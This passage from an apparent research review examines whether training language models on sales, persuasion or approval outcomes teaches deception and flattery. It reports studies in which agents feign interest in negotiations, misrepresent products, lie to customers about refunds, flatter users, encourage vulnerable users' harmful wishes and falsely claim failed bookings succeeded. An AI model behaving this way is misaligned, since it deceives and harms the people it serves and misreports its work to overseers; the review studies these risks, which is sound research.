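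In the imitation stage, the model learned from ads that contractors and a larger language model had rewritten, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "make actionable". Nobody chose these rewrites for how many clicks they earned, so this stage did not filter by outcome.

For the reinforcement stage, the team collected about 7 million pairs of human-written ads with the same image and target audience but different text. They trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had drawn more clicks. They then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. Pairing the ads guards against confounders such as the trends over time that *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns about in ordinary records.

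Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 advertisers for ten weeks and gave the others a model that had only the imitation stage of training. The AdLlama group got clicks on roughly 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. Only AdLlama had also been trained using click records, so the gain came from that stage.

Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the ads became more misleading. Training on clicks could have made them so, because people click before they find out whether an ad was accurate. The team would have preferred to use purchases but found them too rare to learn from. The reward model picked the more successful of two new ads only 57% of the time. When training went on too long, its scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the team chose an earlier version of the ad-writing model. Advertisers also had to select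 each suggestion before it ran, which provided another check.

*From What Works to Why It Works* reports a much larger change in language. Fine-tuning a model on the results of headline tests raised the share of its headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The training also made the model's language more exaggerated overall and narrowed its vocabulary. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) appears to describe the same project. It reports using 32,487 tests from the website Upworthy, which compared 150,817 versions in all.

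That increase is far more than filtering once should produce. The tests had an average of 4.6 versions each, so keeping only the winners could multiply a word's share by about 4.6 at most. If Upworthy's writers had used "shocking" in 0.7% of their headlines, it would appear in at most about 3% of the filtered data. Either the writers used it much more often than the untrained model did, or the training favored winning words much more strongly than a filter would, or the model overlearned a few of them.

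Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing a model pick up a dubious tactic from human text with known outcomes. But a headline that contains "shocking" can still be accurate, and writing a headline doesn't involve wearing someone down over a thirty-turn conversation.

### Negotiators that learned from human play

An older bargaining experiment is more informative about when deception appears. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) recorded 5,808 short negotiations between online workers. Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree. The items were worth points, and neither player could see how many each item was worth to the other.

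The researchers first trained a model to imitate the players in all of these negotiations, whether the results were good or bad. It wrote fluent messages but conceded too easily. They then tried two ways of making it pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The other was planning, in which the model drafted ten possible messages, simulated how the negotiation might end after each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

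Lewis and colleagues report one deceptive move, which is feigning interest in items that are worth nothing to the model. In their example, two hats were worth 5 points each to a model with both improvements, and everything else was worth zero. The model first asked for the hats and all four books. When the human refused, it offered to take only the hats, as though giving up the books were a concession. It got the full 10 points and the human got 6.

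Lewis and colleagues attribute the deception to the pursuit of points, not to imitation. They explain that the human players were generally honest, so a model trained only to imitate them would seldom produce a deceptive message, while a model trained to score points may learn to deceive because it earns more of them. The explanation is convincing, but they don't report how many deceptive messages each version of the model produced. A few players may also have feigned interest, and the imitation model may occasionally have done the same.

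Another misleading habit can be traced more clearly to the human records. People usually wrote "I agree" near the end of a negotiation, and their partners rarely went on bargaining afterwards. The model with both improvements often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which its human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that training and planning led the model to use the phrase to make acceptance more likely. The players had used it honestly, so a search of the human records for manipulative phrases would not have flagged it.

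The table shows how each version did against people. Scores are out of 10 and include zeros for failed negotiations.

| Version | Deals reached | Model's average score | Human's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| With planning | 72% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With both | 57% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

People often walked away from the most stubborn version, even though they lost points by doing so. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model, but the lost deals cancelled out the gain. Practising against a model that gives in easily had not prepared it for people who don't. The figures also suggest that the effect of filtering these negotiations would depend heavily on the label used. Keeping the ones that ended in a deal would favour players who compromise, while keeping the highest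 individual scores would favour hard bargainers and anyone who bluffed successfully.

The behavior of Cicero, the agent Meta introduced in 2022 to play the strategy game Diplomacy, is similarly hard to attribute, which makes it poor evidence about what imitation alone teaches. Diplomacy players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero combined language models with a separate system for strategic reasoning, so a broken promise could come from imitating human players or from a change of plan after the promise.

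### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained one model on successful human conversations and another on an unfiltered sample, then compared how often each manipulates people. Their results therefore can't isolate the effect of filtering for success.

A simple experiment could use the firm with 10,000 calls and 2,000 sales. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on the 2,000 calls that ended in a sale and a second copy on 2,000 calls drawn at random. The two sets should be the same size because a model trained on more examples may imitate better for that reason alone. Researchers would also test the original model to see how it behaved before fine-tuning. A third copy, trained on 2,000 failed calls, would be useful because a tactic that the filter favours should be rarest in its output.

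The successful calls may over-represent top sellers and their personal habits. Researchers could control for this by training another copy of the model on random calls, with each seller appearing as often as in the successful calls. If the copy trained on successful calls still used more false deadlines than this one, the difference would not come merely from which sellers' calls the filter kept.

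Each model would then talk to the same kinds of customers about a product whose price and features the researchers know. It would also continue a fixed set of unfinished conversations. Some of these would break off just after the customer's second refusal, where pressure rose most sharply in the earlier arithmetic. Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply would count flattery, pressure and false statements separately. They should also note whether each false statement helps the sale, since the TeleBot results suggest that models trained on human calls may invent facts for other reasons.

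The test would have to be large, because a single filter has only a mild effect. Suppose the false deadline appears in 10% of the random calls and 15% of the successful ones, and the models copy those rates exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 700 test conversations per model. For a rarer tactic that rises from 1% to 1.5%, they would need nearly 8,000. A small study that found no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same data can turn out differently.

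A cheaper version could use the negotiation records, which Lewis and colleagues made public. The records include what every item is worth to each player, so a program could flag players who demand an item that is worthless to them and later give it up. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) has already used this game to examine how agents mislead each other about value. Researchers could train one model on the players with the best scores and another on a random selection. Some players were assigned more favorable values than others, but the 5,808 negotiations used only 2,236 different set-ups, so researchers could often compare players who faced the same one. However, these players were mostly honest, so selecting the best scores would pick out little deception. Commercial sales calls would be a more demanding test, and the companies that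 record them already have both the successful and the failed calls.

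## What do controlled experiments on selecting for sales and persuasion show?

In controlled experiments, training a model on text selected for how well it sells or persuades sometimes makes the model more deceptive, but the effects are mostly small and inconsistent. Language models wrote the text in all three main studies, so none of them tests human demonstrations. Unlike the studies of human records, however, these studies measured how deceptive a model was before and after training on the selected text.

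### Sales pitches chosen by simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. In the sales task, the model wrote two one-paragraph pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products sold on Amazon, based on the product description. It was told to encourage customers to buy while staying true to that description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from short character sketches, then chose between the two pitches.

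For each product, El and Zou kept whichever of two pitches most customers preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. They then fine-tuned the model on these winners, a method called rejection fine-tuning. The trained model competed with the original on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked both models' pitches for misrepresentation. They used candidates' biographies and news articles in the same way for the other two tasks.

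The table shows the effect of rejection fine-tuning. A gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3% of the audience's choices and the original won 43.7%.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain | +0.1 | +6.3 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Elections: gain | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
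| Social media: gain | +5.4 | +2.8 |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |

Nine of the ten measures of bad behaviour rose, most of them very little. Qwen's misrepresentation increased by 57%, from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 before training to about 15 after, while its sales barely increased. Llama sold a good deal more after training, but its misleading pitches rose only from about 23 to 25. Chance could easily account for both increases in misleading pitches. GPT-4o's labels also varied between runs: when El and Zou repeated the check on the original Llama's pitches, it flagged 1.76% in one run and 2.54% in two others.

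The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts. After training, about 41 in 1,024 contained figures that were not in the news article, compared with about 17 before, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The same training lowered Llama's count from about 80 to 68.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% sales gain accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms. The 14.0% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, comes from text feedback, which also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the pitches. That method raised sales by 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from one model trained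 in one way. With text feedback, Qwen gained 7.5 points, and the share of its posts with unsupported figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

El and Zou don't report whether misleading drafts won more often than honest ones, which determines whether the filter increases misrepresentation in the training data. As noted earlier, keeping one of two drafts can at most double a tactic's share of that data. Misleading drafts would have needed to win about 79% of their contests for the filter to explain Qwen's extra misrepresentation, and 53% to explain Llama's. Qwen's unsupported figures on social media rose by a factor of 2.4, more than the filter should produce by itself. Part of that rise may be luck, and part may be a side effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing. A copy trained on randomly chosen drafts would separate this side effect from the filter's effect, but El and Zou compared their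 trained models only with the untrained originals.

They repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Qwen's sales rose by 4.0 points with this audience, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose only from 1.17% to 1.27%. With the first audience, misrepresentation had risen more and sales had hardly changed. With the second audience, unsupported figures on social media became less common in both models after rejection fine-tuning. Misrepresentation and populist language were the only measures that rose in both models with both audiences. The populism check looks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which can win votes without deceiving anyone.

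The other checks are rough too. The disinformation check flags any figure that isn't in the source, even if the figure is true. The misrepresentation check agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 pitches. El and Zou illustrate misrepresentation with pitches for a Garmin watch case. The original model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as silicone, which isn't in the product description. The simulated customers read only the pitches, so they couldn't have known this detail was made up. El and Zou suggest that real people, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrication and so weaken the effect.

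In an online survey covering 49 products, real people also compared the pitches. The 38 participants chose the description that made them more likely to buy, and they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated gain. This doesn't settle the question, because the survey tested the Llama model trained with text feedback and so doesn't directly cover rejection fine-tuning. The reported p-value also treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people.

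Pitches that win over simulated customers can evidently appeal to real ones. Deception is unlikely to be the reason, because at the measured rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. That is too few to produce a six-point preference, even if those pitches had won every vote.

### Political conversations that changed people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion on real people, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a language model that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group talked with a model about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. A version of GPT-4o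 with web search scored the accuracy of every factual claim, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The second experiment included something close to outcome filtering. The researchers fine-tuned two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. On average, fine-tuning raised the persuasive effect by 0.26 points from a baseline of 7.3, but this increase was not statistically significant. It also raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points.

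According to their supplement, Hackenburg and colleagues first removed the conversations written by six weak models, which were less persuasive in conversation than GPT-4o was with a single written message. For the rest, they predicted each person's final rating from their initial rating, the issue, their confidence, how much the issue mattered to them, and details such as age, education, political views and trust in AI. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction.

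Noise could explain why this barely improved persuasion. The standard errors in the supplement imply that final ratings varied by about 15 points between people who had the same kind of conversation, even after allowing for their initial ratings. Animal breeders, who also select on noisy results, use a formula for the expected gain from one round of selection:

$$\text{gain} = i \times \frac{s^2}{\sigma}$$

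Here $i$ is 1.27 when the best quarter is kept, $s$ is the standard deviation of how persuasive the conversations really were, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results. If $s$ is 2 points and $\sigma$ is 15, even a model that copies the selected conversations perfectly would gain only about 0.3 points, which is close to what the experiment found. The value of 2 is an assumption, but it seems generous enough, because the best of the eight persuasion strategies in the study gained only 2.3 points over an instruction simply to be persuasive.

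Some people are also easier to persuade than others, like the warm leads in the sales example. Adjusting for age, views and confidence removes only part of this difference. Because the researchers assigned people to models at random, persuadable people would mostly have added noise. But they could still have made a model's typical replies to people who were already agreeing with it look more persuasive than they were.

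The improvement in accuracy probably depends more on which model wrote the conversations than on their outcomes. GPT-4o wrote about three quarters of the conversations available to the filter. In the first experiment, 85% of its claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the large Llama model and 69% for the small one. Copying GPT-4o should therefore have made both Llamas more accurate, even without selecting its most successful conversations.

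The large Llama had little persuasive skill to gain from copying GPT-4o, since its effect of 8.7 points was already slightly above GPT-4o's 8.4. The small Llama, at 5.2 points, had more to gain. If it had caught up with GPT-4o, the average gain across the two models would have been about 1 point, which is outside the margin of error. The models seem to have picked up GPT-4o's accuracy more readily than its persuasiveness.

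According to the supplement, the models without fine-tuning each received one of the eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. It lists no such assignment for the fine-tuned versions, so the two groups differed in their instructions as well as their training, which further weakens the comparison. Some strategies made the models more persuasive and others less, which could have hidden a small gain or loss from fine-tuning. The study also had no model fine-tuned on randomly chosen conversations.

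The researchers increased persuasion more when they used much the same records to train a reward model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, both successful and unsuccessful, to predict how much a conversation would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A reward model can average over thousands of noisy results to learn what usually works, whereas filtering keeps conversations that succeeded by luck as good examples.

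Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 gained less from the reward model, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

### More claims, and more false ones

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The researchers told one version of the large Llama to argue using facts and evidence, and another to use fabricated information. The second version's share of accurate claims was 2.5 points lower, and it was 0.73 points less persuasive, though that difference could be chance. This is a weak test because the instruction to fabricate had little effect on how much the model fabricated. But across the study's many conditions, those with more false claims were also not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

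Across the eight strategies, those that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim per conversation. The most effective strategy was to present plenty of facts and evidence, but this made some models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue this way, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under the other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

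Selecting for persuasion could therefore spread false claims even if people respond only to the amount of apparent evidence. The falsehoods would be a by-product, but people who believed them would still be deceived. The number of claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at the average rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

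### Customer service agents with a reason to lie

In both of those studies the models could succeed without deceiving anyone. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test with a sharper conflict of incentives. A model plays a customer service agent for a company that would rather not give a customer what she is owed. For example, the policy entitles her to a refund on her card, but the company would prefer to give her store credit.

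Before the conversation, the agent answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. Only cases it answers correctly count, which helps separate lies from mistakes. The agent then receives a private note that a cash refund will count against its performance and that it should avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The note contains no instruction to lie. GPT-4o-mini plays the customer, who can look up the policy, and GPT-5.1 judges whether the agent made a false claim.

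Under this pressure, 18 models lied in about a quarter of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about half the time. When the models had no incentive to withhold anything, none of those with reported results lied in more than 2.1% of cases.

The researchers then tested selection directly by fine-tuning copies of Llama-3.1-8B on its own conversations. They trained some copies on conversations that ended as the company wanted and others on conversations in which the customer got what she was owed. The original model lied in 51% of new cases. Selecting for the company's outcome raised that to 52% (+1 point, 95% interval −8 to +9), while selecting for the customer's outcome lowered it to 40% (−11 points, interval −18 to −3).

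The experiment is too limited to show that selection can teach honesty but not deception. Only 10% of the original model's conversations ended in the company's favour, compared with 49% in the customer's, so there were far fewer examples of the company's success to learn from. The researchers trained only a small add-on to each model (a LoRA adapter), with two training runs per method, and didn't tune the training settings to the task. They warn that the null result doesn't rule out that other training could increase lying.

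A second set of runs suggests that the test could easily have missed such an increase. In these runs, the researchers selected conversations by whether GPT-5.1 had found a lie in them. Training on conversations with lies raised lying only from 47% to 52%, and the interval for the change included zero, even though this is about as directly as a filter can select for lying. Training on conversations without lies lowered it by 2 points. Because selecting for lies had no clear effect, the lack of an effect from selecting for the company's outcome is weak evidence that such a filter is safe.

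It would help to know what share of the conversations that ended in the company's favour contained a lie. If nearly all of them did, a well-fitted model should have lied much more often than it did, so the training was probably too weak. If only half did, lying had a lift of about 1, meaning it was about as common in the selected conversations as in the full set, and the filter gave the model no extra lying to learn from. Either is possible, because an agent can issue store credit without inventing a reason for it.

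The agent's lies succeeded more often after fine-tuning on conversations selected by GPT-5.1's verdict. In conversations where the agent had no incentive to lie, its lies succeeded 41% of the time before training, 77% after training on conversations with lies, and 76% after training on those without. Since both kinds of selection had nearly the same effect, the increase is more likely due to fine-tuning on these conversations than to the choice between them. The percentages also come from few cases if lies are as rare in this setting for Llama as for the other models.

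The researchers also tried 50 steps of reinforcement learning on the final outcome. The rate of lying moved 2 points in the expected direction for each reward, well within the margin of error. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, lied in 21% of cases before training, 23% after fine-tuning for the company's outcome, and 18% after fine-tuning for the customer's. These differences are also in the expected direction, but the uncertainty intervals are too wide to support a conclusion.

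### Comparing the experiments

The table compares the main results. KnownLieBench doesn't give a separate figure for how much more often the trained models achieved the outcome used for selection.

| Experiment | Who wrote the text | Who judged it | Selection method | Gain in points | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou, sales, Qwen | The model itself | Simulated customers | Fine-tuning on the better of two pitches | +0.1 | Misleading pitches: 0.91% → 1.43% |
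| El and Zou, sales, Llama | The model itself | Simulated customers | Fine-tuning on the better of two pitches | +6.3 | Misleading pitches: 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fine-tuning | Mostly GPT-4o | Real people | Fine-tuning on the best quarter of conversations | +0.26, not significant | Accurate claims: +4.89 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward model | Llama models | A reward model trained on real people's ratings | Best of 12 replies at each turn | +2.32 | Accurate claims: −2.22 points |
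| KnownLieBench, company's outcome | The model itself | Final outcome with a simulated customer | Fine-tuning on successes | Not given | Lying: +1 point, not significant |
| KnownLieBench, customer's outcome | The model itself | Final outcome with a simulated customer | Fine-tuning on successes | Not given | Lying: −11 points |

The political persuasion results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which filtering once changes behaviour much less than picking the best of many replies. They don't isolate the strength of selection, though, because the fine-tuned models were also copying GPT-4o. The KnownLieBench runs come closer to isolating the choice of outcome, because both sets of training conversations came from the same model. The two trained versions ended up 12 points apart in how often they lied. However, the set selected for the customer's outcome was larger, so these runs don't fully isolate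 the choice of outcome either.

The effect of selection also depends on how much deception the original text contains. El and Zou's models, which were told to stay truthful, misrepresented products in only 1% to 2% of their pitches, so even a filter that doubled that rate would have left it low. A newer model that almost never lies under pressure would give a filter even less deception to select. Human sales records could contain much more, as the audits of Indian insurance agents suggest. The small absolute changes in these experiments therefore don't set an upper limit on the change that selecting from dishonest human sellers could produce.

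All three studies focus on false statements, so they provide little evidence about flattery or pressure. The KnownLieBench judge also recorded deadlines and appeals to scarcity, the category closest to the false deadline. In early checks, its verdicts disagreed with human labels in about a third of cases, and the researchers excluded them from the measure of sales tactics. A model could therefore have become much pushier in any of these experiments without a change in the main results.

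### Do tactics learned in sales spread to other tasks?

None of the three studies directly tested whether a model that learns to mislead customers would also mislead people elsewhere, for instance when summarising a report or answering a medical question. El and Zou tested their sales models on new products, their campaign models on new candidates and their social media models on new articles. The KnownLieBench researchers trained on cases from all eight of their service areas and tested on new cases from the same areas.

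Experiments with other kinds of training give some reason for concern, because learning to do something bad in one setting can change a model's behaviour in another. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on narrow, unsafe data and found harmful or deceptive behaviour outside the area of training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cites a finding by Denison and colleagues that models trained on rewards they could game sometimes went on to tamper with the reward itself.

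Unlike data chosen because it is unsafe, data selected for sales is mostly honest, with many examples of ordinary good salesmanship for every invented detail. It is not known whether such a small proportion of deception is enough to make a model deceive outside sales, and the answer may depend on how obviously wrong the deceptive examples are. A false deadline in a sales call looks much like a true one, so a model may learn it as a sales phrase without becoming more likely to deceive in general.

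Penalising a model during training for moving too far from the original, as described earlier, might contain any spread of harmful behaviour. El and Zou cite research by Kaczér and colleagues in which such a penalty reduced the spread but also made the model worse at its task. A firm that used this penalty when training a model to sell would give up some sales.

El and Zou could easily test whether the effect spreads beyond sales with what they already have. They could ask the sales-trained models to write posts about news articles and count the figures that don't appear in the source, then do the same with copies fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches. If the count rose only in the models trained on winning pitches, that would be evidence that selecting for sales had made them less truthful about things they weren't selling.

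## Does selecting for approval or positive sentiment teach flattery?

People who rate replies favour agreeable ones, but usually only slightly. Developers who optimised models hard for approval got flattery and, in simulations, much worse behaviour. The one measurement of human text selected by upvotes found very little extra sycophancy in the winning replies.

### When the judge is the person being flattered

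Flattery helps a sale only if it changes how the customer spends her money. A rating records how she feels about the conversation, which flattery affects directly, and she can give a high rating without spending anything. This fits the earlier findings that ingratiation raised liking more than performance ratings, and that compliments increased sales of accessories but not of fitness machines. A sentiment score is an even looser measure, because a program computes it from the customer's words without asking her anything. In the software support study, customers' messages became friendlier without a visible rise in satisfaction.

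Selecting for approval also penalises answers that give bad news. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a support agent about a machine whose warranty has expired. In 900 chats, the agent tells them it has expired, and 20% of these customers give a thumbs-up. In the other 100, the agent praises the customer's care of the machine and says something can surely be arranged, and 60% give a thumbs-up. Keeping only the approved chats leaves 180 honest answers and 60 flattering ones, so the flattering share of the data rises from 10% to 25%.

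Much of the research uses paid raters, who often judge replies to questions they didn't ask, or forum voters, who judge replies addressed to somebody else. These judges have little reason to reward flattery aimed at another person, so their choices may understate how much customers' own ratings would favour it.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of model-written replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of being picked. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.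 If a feature raised that chance from 50% to 56%, a filter that kept only the picked replies would keep 56% of replies with the feature and 44% of the replies they were paired with, a lift of about 1.3.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because each was the best of 4,096 drafts while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

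Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder questions. These raters didn't hold the misconception themselves, so a response that agreed with it didn't flatter them. They also couldn't look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, they had probably found a false argument convincing.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-*k* selection, with up to 32 candidates, made the tested model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, increasingly repeated users' mistakes and adjusted its feedback to what users said they liked as training went on. Sharma and colleagues also told a model to be sycophantic and selected the best of 4,096 replies on the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the replies selected by the reward model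 were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by a perfect judge of truth.

A newer analysis separates deserved agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They covered three collections:

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
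|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this agreement was justified, such as when a user stated a fact correctly.

When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, so this fits the idea that people reward unwarranted agreement most when it is directed at them. The collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions to raters, which could explain some of the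 variation between them.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

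OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included new ways of using memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI doesn't describe a test that removed only the ratings, so we can't tell from this incident how much of the sycophancy came from users' approval.

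OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o shows why a company can miss flattery in its own model. Users seemed to like the new model in a small trial before the release, but OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to train it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive user signals even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A firm that filters support chats by customer rating and then checks the new model's ratings could miss flattery for the same reason. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

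### Training on live reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar signal more systematically at Meta. They used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, and trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by repeatedly picking the best of four replies, using this reward model and others for helpfulness and safety.

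In a live trial, the version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than a version with none, and a version with less weight received 9.7% more. Only about 0.1% of messages get the reaction, so a 28% increase means roughly 3 more per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. That isn't necessarily flattery, but helpfulness and safety scores also fell as the weight on Love grew. The Love reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely react to them with Love, much as customers in the warranty example marked down honest bad news.

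With too much optimisation, the model began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used a heart reaction to end a conversation warmly, so hearts often appeared alongside goodbyes in the records. The counsellors' "you're welcome" was a similar case.

Rare labels also allow much stronger filtering. Under the earlier limit of 1 divided by the success rate, keeping only messages that received a Love reaction could multiply a habit's share by up to 1,000. If a firm's customers approve of nearly everything, an approval filter removes little and so can do little harm or good.

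Optimizing hard for predicted approval can even fail to please people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model trained to raise engagement. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for most successful versions. On internal prompts the rate was only 43.7%, and in the live test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

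Flattery can harm people without displeasing them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the model, misled novices solving problems, and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident. An end-of-chat rating is unlikely to reflect any of these harms, because people usually don't notice that they have become overconfident.

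### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely, and then collected new conversations with the updated model. They did this in four settings:

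| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Hiding the booking tool's failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | The user trying the act, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the risks |
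| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, partly because the selection was so strong. Keeping the top sixteenth of conversations can multiply a behaviour's share by up to 16, so a behaviour that appears in 1% of conversations could reach 16% after one round and 100% after two. Learning from the worst conversations as well adds pressure. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

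The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Notes about each user contained clues to which group they were in, such as a description of someone as easily convinced by the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

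The earlier rule for single turns predicts this, because selection acts separately on each situation the model can tell apart. The model could also use hints unrelated to gullibility. In one version, vulnerable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to use that difference. In another, both kinds of user began with the same message, and the model had to tell them apart from their next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

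Standard tests did not detect most of this. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. The experiment also suggests that tactics can spread to other tasks, which the studies of selling did not settle. The model trained to give risky advice also lied consistently about failed bookings, although it had never been trained on them.

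Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give this kind of feedback, and the booking tool failed every time. The results show what strong selection does when some people reward harm, but not how many people do.

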